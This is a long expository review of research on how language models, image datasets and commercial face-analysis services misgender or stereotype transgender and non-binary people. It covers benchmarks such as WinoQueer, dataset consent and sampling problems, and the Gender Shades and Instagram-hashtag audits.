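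The models misgendered people less than 5 per cent of the time when the original used "he" or "she", but when it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. Gemini, for example, turned a social worker of unstated gender into a "nice lady". If the job or name suggested neither gender, the models chose "he" more often than "she". They also made assumptions about couples. In a message where Eli Thompson cooks for "the husband", GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband". The dataset contains no neopronouns, so rare words cannot explain any of these results.

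The rates were highest for titles and family relationships, but the scoring of these cases is debatable. In one text, the writer calls Mrs. Thompson "they", GPT-4o changes this to "she", and Kotek and colleagues count an error. The change discards the writer's choice of pronoun, but "Mrs." is a cue to gender, and a human editor might well have made the same correction. The social worker is a clearer case, because nothing in the original suggested a woman except the stereotype.

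### Hostile stereotypes

A model can get every pronoun right and still reproduce insults. To choose which insults to test for *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people about stereotypes that had harmed them. About a quarter of the respondents were non-binary, and a fifth described themselves as transgender. The researchers used 182 phrases from the answers to build 45,540 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair are identical except that one names an LGBTQ+ group and the other a majority group. For example, one sentence accuses transgender people of faking their identity, and the other accuses cisgender people of doing so.

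The score measures which sentence the model finds more probable. For a model like BERT, a program hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records the probability that the model gives to the correct word. It then adds up the logarithms:

score(S) = 100 × the sum of ln P(u | the rest of S) over every shared word u

Take the pair "All transgender people are confused" and "All cisgender people are confused", with invented probabilities.

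| Hidden word | Probability with "transgender" | Probability with "cisgender" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| people | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| are | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| confused | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| **Score** | **−683** | **−775** |

The first score is 100 × (−1.61 − 0.51 − 0.11 − 4.61), or about −683. This is higher than −775, so the pair counts as one in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher. The benchmark's bias score is the percentage of such pairs, and 50 means that each kind of sentence scores higher equally often. For models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2, the program calculates each shared word's probability from the preceding words only.

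The program never hides "transgender" or "cisgender", because if it did, the rarer word would lower its sentence's score. Rarity can still affect the result indirectly. Suppose the model gives "confused" a probability of 0.010 in both sentences, but "cisgender" was so rare in its training data that it gives "people" a probability of only 0.30 after that word. The scores are now −683 and −752, so the pair still counts as biased, although the model gives "confused" the same probability for both groups.

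Felkner and colleagues tested 20 models, and all of them scored above 50 overall. The average score was 66.5 overall, 65.4 for sentences about transgender people, and 70.8 for those about non-binary people. Scores for individual models varied much more. On the transgender sentences, one version of BERT scored 92 and one version of GPT-2 scored 27. RoBERTa-base scored 49 on the transgender sentences, which looks balanced, but 88 on the non-binary ones.

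After Felkner and colleagues further trained 16 of the models on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics, the average score fell from 66.5 to 49.5. Several models ended up well below 50, meaning they now applied the stereotypes more often to straight and cisgender people than to LGBTQ+ people. The researchers admit that nobody has worked out how to interpret such a score.

Beuk and Spanakis (2026) adapted the benchmark to Dutch in *WinoQueer-NL*. They asked 43 LGBTQ+ Dutch speakers which of the American stereotypes they recognised, dropped 26 of the 171, and added 22 that respondents supplied, including blue hair and constantly changing pronouns. The final set has 42,906 pairs.

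The 13 models tested averaged 50.5 overall, almost exactly even. The average was 79.0 for non-binary people, 74.0 for transgender people and 37.0 for gay people. Nearly half the pairs use the broad terms "LGBTQ" or "queer", on which the models mostly scored low, while only 13 per cent concern transgender or non-binary people. Anyone choosing a model by its overall score would have picked XLM-RoBERTa (Base), which had the lowest, 37.4, but scored 90.5 for transgender people.

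Beuk and Spanakis warn that a low score "cannot be read as fairness". Strong preferences in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did here. A model may also avoid the stereotypical sentence because the comparison word fits more naturally there, or because the model is biased against the majority group. The comparison word also affects high scores. People mostly write "cisgender" when they are discussing gender, so the training text probably contains few sentences that describe cisgender people as anything in particular. The Dutch results are strong evidence of unequal treatment, but they do not show how much of it comes from hostility in the training text.

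Ovalle and colleagues measured hostility more directly. They gave GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT prompts that stated someone's gender, such as "Casey is genderfluid and", and scored the continuations with Perspective, a program that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. It classed 16 per cent of the continuations as toxic for "genderfluid", 11 per cent for "genderqueer", 4 per cent for women, 3 per cent each for "transgender" and "nonbinary", and 0.5 per cent for men. A test comparing only men and women would have found the gap between them but missed the two highest rates. To check Perspective's ratings, transgender researchers read 20 of the continuations about transgender people that it had flagged, and agreed that 19 were toxic.

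Most newer chatbots refuse to endorse an insult, so researchers have turned to indirect questions. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, to label positive and negative words as either "cisgender" or "transgender". The score for a category of words is

Bias = (negative share of the words labelled "transgender") + (positive share of the words labelled "cisgender") − 1

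If a model labels four negative words and one positive word "transgender", and four positive words and one negative word "cisgender", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

When asked directly, the models rejected the idea of assigning good traits to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people. But their scores were positive for most categories in both English and Spanish, with consistent bias for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The negative words in the risk category include "harassment", "assault" and "suicide", which a model could link with transgender people because its training text describes harm they suffer. That would not explain a link with "ugliness" or "deceit".

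### People as a medical or legal issue

An answer can be polite, use the right pronouns and still treat a person mainly as a patient or a legal problem. In *Revealed*, an investigation for the LGBTQIA+ newsletter QueerAF, Parsons (2026) put 168 questions about transgender people to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Of the 504 answers, 94 per cent contained at least one medical or legal term. This threshold is very low, because a single mention of the NHS or the Equality Act could put a long answer in the 94 per cent, and some of the questions were about healthcare or policy, where such terms are unavoidable. A better measure would be how often the terms appear in answers to questions about history or personal experience, compared with similar questions about cisgender people.

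*Gender Trouble in Language Models* measured how probable 110 illnesses became after "The person who is nonbinary has", relative to "The person who is a man has", and did the same for other gender terms. The models generally favoured mental illnesses over physical ones for transgender and non-binary terms, but only some did so for women. Both sets of illnesses follow the same gender term, so its rarity should affect them about equally and is unlikely to explain the difference. The association may partly reflect real rates of illness, since Ovalle and colleagues cite research linking discrimination against transgender people with more depression and anxiety. It would still be a poor basis for guessing a particular patient's illness.

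Ovalle and colleagues found a cruder version of the same tendency in the continuations they collected. Almost 99 per cent of the references to genitals followed prompts that described someone as transgender or non-binary. Most of the prompts included such a description, so the figure would have been high even if the references had been spread evenly across prompts, though probably not that high.

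Hirsch and colleagues tested whether such assumptions affect decisions. They invented 100 patients, each with a name, age, sex at birth and gender identity, and told the seven models to act as a clinic's scheduling system. Each model had to choose between a cisgender and a transgender patient for the next appointment, and was given each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

The OpenAI and Gemini models gave significantly more HIV, sexual health and mental health appointments to the transgender patients. For gynaecology and breast care, most models chose the cisgender patients more often. GPT-4o's stated reason for one such choice was that a cisgender woman matched the clinic's typical patient, although the other patient was a transgender man who might have needed the same care. A test that compared only men with women could not have revealed these biases.

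One could defend the gynaecology choices because some transgender men have had the relevant organs removed, and the profiles did not include this information. To test whether missing information explained the preferences, Hirsch and colleagues repeated the test, giving both patients in each pair symptoms that a doctor had rated as equally urgent. The preferences weakened but did not disappear.

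## Photographs labelled by the people in them, and who is missing

Hirsch and colleagues could give their 100 invented patients any gender identity. A test that uses photographs needs real people, and either an observer assigns each person's gender from appearance or the person reports it. Self-reporting removes the observer's guess, but the main collections that use it include, or identify, so few transgender and non-binary people that researchers can learn very little from them about how models treat either group.

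### Who supplies the label

Most collections rely on observers for labels, because their makers took the pictures from the internet and never met the people in them. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compared 27 collections used in fairness tests. Only four included any mention of consent from the people shown.

In Open Images MIAP, a typical observer-labelled collection, annotators marked people as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown", which at least makes clear that the labels describe appearance. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) notes that it has no data on non-binary people. More annotators could not have provided this data, because nobody can tell from a photograph that Robin, in the earlier example, is non-binary rather than a man.

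Researchers often leave out people whose gender annotators found hard to judge. When Xiang and colleagues ran models on MIAP, they excluded everyone whose gender was "unknown", and they dropped the "unsure" or "not sure" entries from two other collections. Removing the hardest cases would make a program that guesses gender seem more accurate. Another collection they used, CelebAMask-HQ, labels people only as "male" or "not male", which groups women with any non-binary people labelled "not male".

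Self-reported labels come from the people in the pictures, who may have filled in a form or added a hashtag to an Instagram photograph. Srinivasan and Bisk used pictures of men and women labelled this way. Self-report matters most where appearance is misleading. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on people who had stated their pronouns. The model often misgendered people whose hair departed from the stereotype, such as those with long hair who use "he". Some of these errors might have gone unnoticed if annotators had labelled the pictures by eye, because they could have made the same mistakes.

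An observer's label is still better for studying how strangers treat people, and a collection can include both observers' labels and people's own. The Chicago Face Database, which psychologists published in 2015, contains portraits of people who identified themselves as female or male, along with other people's ratings, including the share of raters who judged each face to be a woman's. Researchers can therefore look for faces where the two labels differ.

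### What the collections asked

Self-report replaces the researcher's guess with an answer to a question, so the result depends on which answers the form allows.

| Collection | People | Where they were | Answers about gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | 597 in the main set | United States | Female, male |
| Casual Conversations (Meta, 2021) | 3,011 | Five US cities | Male, female, other, n/a |
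| Casual Conversations v2 (Meta, 2023) | 5,567 | Seven countries | Probably five or more |
| FHIBE (Sony, 2025) | 1,981 | 81 countries or regions | Six answers about pronouns |

The first version of Casual Conversations consists of 45,186 short videos of paid participants. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced it, stresses that participants supplied their own age and gender, and describes the collection as evenly distributed over all categories. The gender distribution can be even only between "male" and "female", because *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* found only a few videos under "other" and "n/a". Even a larger "other" category would be hard to interpret, because it might include both non-binary people and transgender men who thought the form was asking about their sex. Daniel would probably answer "male", and nobody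 using the collection could tell that he was transgender.

The second version seems to have offered more gender options. Xiang and colleagues count 23 combinations of gender and age in it, up from 12 in the first. If they divided age into the same five bands they used for their own collection, participants must have chosen at least five different gender answers. But the smallest of the 23 groups has a single entry, so offering more answers did not produce enough people in every group to compare.

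### FHIBE and the pronoun question

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, is Sony AI's attempt to collect pictures for bias tests with the consent of everyone shown. It contains 10,318 photographs. Participants reported their pronouns and could select more than one of "she/her/hers", "he/him/his", "they/them/theirs" and "ze/zir/zirs". They could instead choose "none of the above" or "prefer not to say".

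Sony's researchers did not ask participants for their gender identity or sex. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) explains that including either in a public dataset can put people at risk, whereas people more often make their pronouns public. It adds that none of the three can be read reliably from a picture, so pronouns are no worse in that respect. One line of FHIBE's documentation lists both gender identity and biological sex among the attributes participants reported, but this appears to be a mistake. The project's leader confirmed in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the project collected neither.

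Asking about pronouns protects privacy partly by leaving out information that a test of transgender bias would need. Daniel and a cisgender man would both select "he", and a transgender woman who uses "she" would be in the same group as cisgender women. Robin might select "they", "he" or both. The question, like all the project's materials, was in English. Swahili has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a Kenyan participant may never have had to choose between them in her first language.

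The published accuracy tables compare only "she" with "he", but they allow an estimate of how many people selected neither. FHIBE yields 10,941 pictures of individuals, counting each person separately in photographs that show two. The supplement lists 5,037 of these under "she" and 5,825 under "he", which leaves at least 79, or 0.7 per cent. At the collection's average of 5.5 pictures per person, that is about 14 people, some of whom may have preferred not to answer. The number who use other pronouns could be higher, because someone who selected both "she" and "they" is counted under "she".

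Xiang and colleagues report no conclusions about these people. They excluded groups with fewer than ten members when they looked for the largest gaps in accuracy, and the pronoun gaps they discuss are all between "she" and "he". Excluding tiny groups is good statistical practice, because one unusual picture could otherwise produce a large gap, but it also means that a group can be in the collection without affecting any published comparison.

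The shortage probably began with the recruitment targets. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) state in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony wanted roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, ancestry and pronouns. FHIBE has five age bands and five ancestry regions, so 50 groups fits a plan with two pronoun groups. If that was the plan, the companies that recruited participants had targets for "she" and "he" and no reason to look for people who use other pronouns.

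Another problem with the CLIP test was that the researchers represented "they" with descriptions such as "A photo of a person with non-binary visual features". There is no agreed set of such features, and the researchers themselves argue in the supplement that pronouns need not correspond to anything visible. More participants would not have made it clear which description was correct for Robin.

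FHIBE is more useful for studying gender-nonconforming people, because participants also described their hair, facial hair and make-up. A researcher can compare people who use "he" and have long hair with those who use "he" and have short hair, without knowing whether any of them are transgender. These details can also explain why a program performs differently on the "she" and "he" groups. One face-detection program missed more faces in the "he" group, partly because more people in that group were bald. Programs were worse at judging whether two pictures showed the same person in the "she" group, which Xiang and colleagues traced to more varied hairstyles.

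### Who takes part and who feels safe to answer

People can label their own photographs only if recruiters reach them. FHIBE's participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Hutiri and Hoag add that residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states, including California and Texas, could not take part. Most participants were young, and nearly 45 per cent of the pictures came from Africa. These rules and proportions make it hard to say which transgender or non-binary people the collection represents, though they may suit a test of face detection.

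Those who do take part may have good reasons not to answer fully. Hutiri and Hoag warn that in some jurisdictions a person's pronouns could lead to discrimination over gender identity. Lewis, the transgender man who has told nobody at work, would have to consider that a colleague might find his photograph labelled "he". He might select "she" instead, which would give the collection a self-reported label that contradicts his identity. "Prefer not to say" would be more honest, but so few participants chose anything other than "she" or "he" that this answer might also attract attention.

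According to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), when a participant's appearance seemed not to fit their pronouns, the researchers always deferred to the participant's answer. This is the right rule for a self-reported label, since a correction would replace it with an observer's guess. The disadvantage is that nobody can detect a careless or dishonest answer.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose that 1 per cent of FHIBE's 1,981 participants are transgender or non-binary, which is about 20 people, and that a program classifies 87 per cent of them correctly. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

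margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of people, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. With one photograph per person, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 20) = 0.147, or about 15 percentage points. The program's true accuracy for this group could plausibly be 75 per cent, which would be alarming, or 97 per cent, which might match its accuracy for everyone else.

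The formula is rough for so few people. It gives a range of 72 to 102 per cent, although accuracy cannot exceed 100. A score of exactly 87 per cent is also impossible with 20 people, and the closest is 17 right, or 85 per cent. For that score, the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 64 to 95 per cent, which is about as wide.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed for a chosen margin:

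n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

For a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.1131 / 0.0025, or about 174 people for one group. A researcher who wants separate results for transgender men, transgender women and non-binary people, with the same accuracy and margin for each, needs about 522 people.

The assumption of 1 per cent is reasonable, but estimates vary with the question and the population. Canada's 2021 census, which recorded both sex at birth and gender, classed 0.33 per cent of people aged 15 and over as transgender or non-binary. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 0.5 per cent of people aged 16 and over said their gender identity differed from their sex registered at birth, although the statistics office has since warned that some respondents may have misunderstood the question. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 1.6 per cent of US adults, and about 5 per cent of those under 30,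 said they were transgender or non-binary.

*A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, gives a figure based on a different definition. Of its 1,060 American participants, 15 identified as non-binary, three as genderfluid and one as agender, or 1.8 per cent in total. This figure excludes transgender men and women who chose "male" or "female".

| Source of the share | Who is in it | Share | Expected among 1,981 people | Margin at 87% accuracy |
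|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian census | Transgender and non-binary people | 0.33% | 7 | 25 points |
| Census of England and Wales | People whose identity differs from registered sex | 0.5% | 10 | 21 points |
| Pew survey | Transgender and non-binary adults | 1.6% | 32 | 12 points |
| *A Cracked Mirror* | Non-binary, genderfluid and agender adults | 1.8% | 36 | 11 points |

Even the highest share leaves a margin of 11 points. None of these figures comes from the African and Asian countries where most of FHIBE's pictures originated, so the expected numbers are only a guide. *A Cracked Mirror* shows the practical result. Its researchers recruited a sample that matched the American population by sex, age and ethnicity, then judged it "irresponsible" to plot the answers of the 19 other participants beside those of 585 women and 450 men.

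Taking more pictures of the same people reduces the margin of error less than photographing new people would. If a program misclassifies Ruth in one picture because of her short hair, it will probably do so in the next. Twenty people with an average of 5.5 pictures each provide 110 pictures, which would give a margin of 6 points if each showed a different person. But if the correlation between errors on the same person were 0.5, the 110 pictures would give only as much information as about 34 independent ones, and the margin would be 11 points.

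The better remedy is oversampling, or recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 collecting images, or about $156 for each person in the final collection. If 1 per cent of the population is transgender or non-binary, a random sample would need 17,400 people to include 174 from that group, which would cost about $2.7 million at that price. Recruiting 174 directly would cost about $27,000 if they were no harder to find than anyone else, and still far less than $2.7 million if each cost several times as much to recruit. Researchers must then weight the group at its true 1 per cent when they calculate overall accuracy, but not when they report the group's own result.

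### The YouTube transition videos

A cheaper way to get pictures of transgender people is to collect ones they have already posted. In the early 2010s, researchers led by Karl Ricanek at the University of North Carolina Wilmington built a dataset from YouTube videos in which 38 people documented their transitions. They called it the HRT dataset, after hormone replacement therapy. Hormones change how fat is distributed in the face, and the researchers wanted to know whether face recognition could still identify a person afterwards.

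*Periocular Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez and Bigun, 2023) reviews software that identifies people from the area around the eyes. The best result it lists for naming the right person at the first attempt is about 58 per cent on the HRT dataset, compared with 98 per cent on a large standard collection of faces. A transgender traveller with an old passport photograph could encounter such errors at an automated border gate.

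But the people in the videos had not agreed to take part. The Verge reported in 2017 that some of them learned of the dataset only after their pictures appeared in research papers. Ricanek said he had shared only links to the videos, for research, and had stopped some years earlier. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin later obtained university records and found that copies of the videos remained in an unprotected online folder until 2021.

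The videos were public, but the people who made them were mostly addressing others who were considering or going through a transition, and posting a video does not give researchers permission to use someone's face in biometric research. The purpose of the research made this worse, because software that matches pictures from before and after a transition can help a traveller through a border gate but can also help a stranger find a transgender woman's old photographs and former name. Someone in the videos might have accepted that risk for the sake of better software, but nobody gave them the choice.

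### Better questions and safer collection

A good form includes only the questions the analysis needs. A study of misgendering needs participants' gender identity, and perhaps their pronouns. If the researchers also need to distinguish transgender from cisgender people, they can ask about sex recorded at birth in a separate question. Daniel could answer "man" to the question about gender and "female" to the question about sex recorded at birth. A test of whether a program can find a face may need neither answer. Asking both questions when only one is necessary creates a record that reveals who is transgender.

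People also need a way to give an answer that is not on the list. FHIBE's participants could type in an eye colour or a hairstyle but not their pronouns, so a person who uses "xe" could select only "none of the above". An unusual typed answer can identify someone, though. In the public files, Xiang and colleagues replaced typed answers with "not listed".

A person's gender can change between photographs. FHIBE's pictures date from 2011 to 2024, and participants reported their pronouns separately for each, so they could label an old photograph as they consider accurate. But the public files identify which pictures show the same person, so a change from "she" to "he" could disclose a transition. Participants need to know this before they submit an old picture, and collectors could reduce the risk by not linking such pictures publicly.

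Recruiters also need to look for members of a small group in more than one place. Sony AI's staff noticed that the companies recruiting for FHIBE met their targets for each category separately but not in combination. For example, they sent pictures of people with many skin tones, but only the white people were swimming or doing yoga. If every transgender participant came from one city's support group, a test could not separate the effect of being transgender from the effects of age, clothing or the room. Support groups also mainly reach people who are open about their identity, so recruiting through them would miss Lewis.

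Paying participants is fair, but it can attract false answers. FHIBE's participants received a median of 12 times the applicable minimum wage, and recruiters generally offered more to people from groups that were hard to find. Xiang and colleagues believe this may have encouraged fraud. They removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 of them online.

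False answers distort data on small groups the most. In a collection of 1,981 people, 20 of them transgender, if 1 per cent of the other 1,961 falsely claimed to be transgender, they would make up about half of the apparent group. People who misread a census question can have the same effect. Demanding proof, such as medical records, would be intrusive and would exclude many transgender people. Collectors can instead pay everyone the same and not reveal which answers they are looking for.

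Participants should also be able to leave. Anyone in FHIBE can ask Sony to delete their pictures and still keep the payment. Sony then issues a new version, tells users to delete the old one, and tries to substitute a picture of someone with similar pronouns, age and ancestry. For a group of about 14 people there may be no close substitute, and losing one person from a group of 20 removes a twentieth of the evidence. This is a reason to recruit more people than the formula requires rather than make leaving harder.

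Consent should also cover later uses. The first Casual Conversations paper tested deepfake detectors and software that estimates age and gender from faces. Within months, *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) added transcripts of the participants' speech so that others could test speech recognition on the same people. This was useful, but a transgender participant who was comfortable with software being tested on her face might have felt differently about her voice.

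### Whether to collect the labels at all

The most serious objection is that a collection made to detect harm to transgender people can itself cause harm. Once a photograph labelled "transgender woman" is public, its makers cannot fully take it back. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that they cannot guarantee anonymity, and that withdrawing from the collection does not affect software others have already derived from the data. FHIBE's terms forbid users to identify the participants, infer their gender or train ordinary models on their pictures. But anyone with a valid email address who accepts the terms gets immediate access, so the protection depends on users following them.

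Without any labels, however, nobody can measure the errors. Xiang says in the AIhub interview that a collection that omits all sensitive attributes is useless as a fairness benchmark. Developers could keep reporting high accuracy for men and women, and a transgender person who complained of being misclassified would have only their own experience to cite.

The calculation above weakens the case for a small public collection. A file that identifies 20 transgender people exposes all of them, but its estimates still have a margin of error of 15 points. It would be better to recruit enough people to answer the question, or to leave the label out.

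The case for collecting the labels is stronger if they stay private. For disability and pregnancy, Sony published only totals, not individual answers. Collectors could go further with gender identity by keeping the pictures and labels on a secure computer, running developers' models there, and publishing only each group's accuracy. An intruder or a dishonest employee could still expose the participants, but far fewer people would have the opportunity. Outside researchers would have to trust the published figures because they could not check the labels.

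## How software guesses gender from a face

Few photographs come with the subject's own statement of their gender, so companies and researchers often use software to supply the label. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reports that such software has been a regular topic of face-recognition research since 1990. Developers can still buy it. Amazon's Rekognition service, for example, can return a gender for each face, along with an age range and whether the person has a beard or is smiling, according to the AWS reference page *FaceDetail*. The label is right for most people. How often it is right for transgender people, and what "right" means, both depend on how the program derives the label from the picture.

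### From a photograph to a label

Quaresmini and Zanotti divide the process into four steps. The program first finds the face and crops the picture around it. According to AWS's *detect-faces* documentation, Rekognition works best on faces seen from the front and may miss one that is turned away or partly covered. Someone whose face the program misses gets no gender label and is left out of any accuracy figure that counts only labelled faces.

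Next, the program resizes and aligns the face so the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every picture. It also evens out the brightness and contrast and removes the neck and background.

The program then converts the face into features, which are numbers that help separate one label from the other. Some programs measure the positions of key points on the face, and others measure the texture of the whole image. A neural network learns its own features during training, without anyone specifying that the jaw or the eyebrows should count. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (Wu, Protopapas and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes a picture of 227 by 227 pixels and passes it through six layers of filters, each responding to patterns in the output of the layer before.

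Finally, the program assigns a label. A typical network calculates a score for each label, a for "female" and b for "male", and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(female) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a is 3 and b is 1, P(female) is 0.88 and P(male) is 0.12, so the program returns "female" with a confidence of 0.88. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the higher one cannot be below 0.5. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) noticed this pattern in the commercial services they examined in *How Computers See Gender*. In one example they reproduce, the service Kairos gave 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female. No pair of scores means "neither". Robin, the non-binary person in the earlier example, could get scores close to 0.5 for both labels, but that would only mean that Robin's face resembles the "male" and "female" training pictures about equally.

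Developers who keep the label and discard the score lose even that information. Clarifai, another service, gave a young woman standing next to a statue nearly equal scores of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A wrong label can also have a high score. Clarifai misclassified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket, with a confidence of 0.951. The score measures how well a face fits the pattern of the training labels, so it is no more reliable than those labels.

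### Where the training labels come from

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's filters to make the recorded label for each picture more probable. These labels usually come from people who judged the pictures by eye. If they mistook Ruth, the short-haired woman in the earlier example, for a man, training would push the network towards repeating the error.

Models now do some of this labelling. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used vision-language models to label 3 million sections of pictures from the internet, then trained a classifier on those labels. The options were "male", "female", "mixed" for a section showing both, and "unclear". The "unclear" category was unstable, which the paper attributes to the lack of a clear standard for what counts as a visual cue to gender. It describes the labels as perceived gender and says they do not cover non-binary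 people.

Earlier researchers were rarely so explicit. Keyes read 58 papers, published from 1995 to 2017, that developed gender recognition or used it to test other methods. Of these, 94.8 per cent treated gender as having two categories, 72.4 per cent as unchangeable and 60.3 per cent as physical. Among the papers mainly about gender, 82.1 per cent treated it as physical. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig". Keyes objects that they did not consider whether the person was transgender or gender-nonconforming, which a photograph could not have shown.

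Keyes counted a paper as treating gender as binary if it used two labels without comment, so the 94.8 per cent figure may reflect the datasets more than the researchers' beliefs. Someone who thinks the categories are sexes would also accept treating them as binary, fixed and physical, and would object only to calling them gender.

### Face shape, hair and make-up

It is hard to tell which cues decide the label. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite research that maps the most influential regions of the face, but also studies in which hairstyle seems to play a crucial role, even in programs meant to analyse only the face. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a study by Muthukumar and others, which found that the eyes, cheeks and lips were the most predictive features and that hair length did not predict accuracy. People also wear make-up on those features, so this result does not separate the effect of face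 shape from that of cosmetics.

Bodily features probably affect the label. Wu and colleagues found that their first network did well on adults but had trouble with children, whose faces do not yet show the differences that develop at puberty. But no single feature determines the label. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a bearded transgender man whom Microsoft's service misclassified. They also describe a shirtless transgender man with chest-surgery scars, whom Amazon's service labelled female and three other services labelled male. IBM's service labelled a man in drag female, while Microsoft's labelled him male.

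These cases show that the services weigh cues differently, but not how they weigh them. A cleaner test would use photographs of the same people with and without make-up, or with their hair up and down, so that only one cue changed at a time.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of these programs, compared their accuracy across skin colours. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. IBM's service mislabelled 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8 per cent, from Face++. The services' overall accuracy, between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent, hid this gap.

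Buolamwini and Gebru used only two categories because the services did. They labeled each politician based on name, title and photograph, and state that "female" and "male" mean people perceived as women and men. The companies' documentation did not specify whether the services were meant to classify sex or gender identity. This presumably made no difference for most of the politicians, but it means the audit could not have measured how the services treat transgender people.

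ITIF (2019), a US technology think tank, accepted that some systems had been less accurate on darker-skinned and female faces, but called an error study of this kind misleading because it ignored confidence scores. A customer can discard labels that score below, say, 0.9 and make fewer mistakes with the rest. This is a reasonable point about services that return a score, but Microsoft and Face++ did not return one for gender when Buolamwini and Gebru tested them. IBM did. Its scores for darker-skinned women ranged from about 0.75 to 1, while those for lighter-skinned people were close to 1. A cut-off of 0.9 would have left some darker-skinned women without a label and had little effect on anyone else.

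### Seven hashtags on Instagram

Scheuerman and colleagues carried out the main test of commercial services on transgender people. They first examined ten services, eight of which classified gender, each with two categories. Seven called these male and female. Clarifai called its attribute "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine", which more accurately describes what a program can obtain from a picture.

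For the test, the researchers needed photographs of people who had stated their gender. They asked seven queer, transgender or non-binary acquaintances for gender terms, and chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags and unlikely to have several meanings: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. They took pictures from Instagram's recent posts because its top posts favour celebrities and influencers. Each picture had to show one face, at least three-quarters visible, without heavy filters or blurring. This left 350 photographs for each hashtag, or 2,450 in total.

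Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft supplied the gender classifiers. Scheuerman and colleagues counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
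| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

Scheuerman and colleagues inferred the 0 per cent accuracy for the three hashtags in the last column, rather than measuring it, because no service could return a correct label for them. They did submit the photographs, and every service applied the label "female" to one person whose caption asked readers, in capitals, not to use "girl" or "she".

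For transgender men the average error rate was 29.5 per cent, about 12 times the rate for #man. Amazon's service labelled 134 of the 350 #transman photographs "female". Its accuracy was therefore 61.7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap from its 95.4 per cent on #man. Clarifai did best on #transman, although the paper's text names Microsoft as the best. The two differ by only 3 points, which could well be chance. Microsoft's perfect score for #woman is less impressive than it looks, because the paper's table lists only 100 photographs for that result instead of 350.

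Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the services' training data contained few transgender people and that its pictures of men were less varied than its pictures of women. A program trained on such pictures would apply a narrower standard for "male", which would explain why the services misclassified transgender men more often than transgender women, but the companies did not disclose their training data. The researchers acknowledge that the transgender women in the sample may also have looked more conventionally feminine than the transgender men looked masculine.

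Hashtags are an imprecise form of self-identification. Many posts had several of these hashtags. Some people under #man may have been transgender, since many transgender men call themselves men, and some under #transwoman may have been non-binary. If #man included transgender men, the true gap between cisgender and transgender men would be somewhat larger than the gap in the table.

The sample could also be unrepresentative in ways that make the measured accuracy too high or too low. Some people post under #transman to document a transition, and may be at an early stage of it. Daniel, the bearded transgender man whom nearly everyone takes for a man, might see no reason to use the hashtag, and including more men like him would raise the accuracy. Lewis, who looks like a woman at work and has told nobody there that he is a man, would probably avoid it too, but more men like him would lower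 the accuracy. The researchers also did not analyse skin colour, so the test cannot show whether darker-skinned transgender women face both kinds of error. They destroyed the photographs afterwards to protect the people in them, so nobody can repeat the test on the same pictures.

### Whether the software detects sex

Scheuerman and colleagues counted it as an error when software labelled a transgender man "female". On another reading, the software was right because it detects sex. The College Fix gave this interpretation of the study in its headline, *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex not gender identity*. Quaresmini and Zanotti also think that the output corresponds at best to female and male, but they draw very different conclusions.

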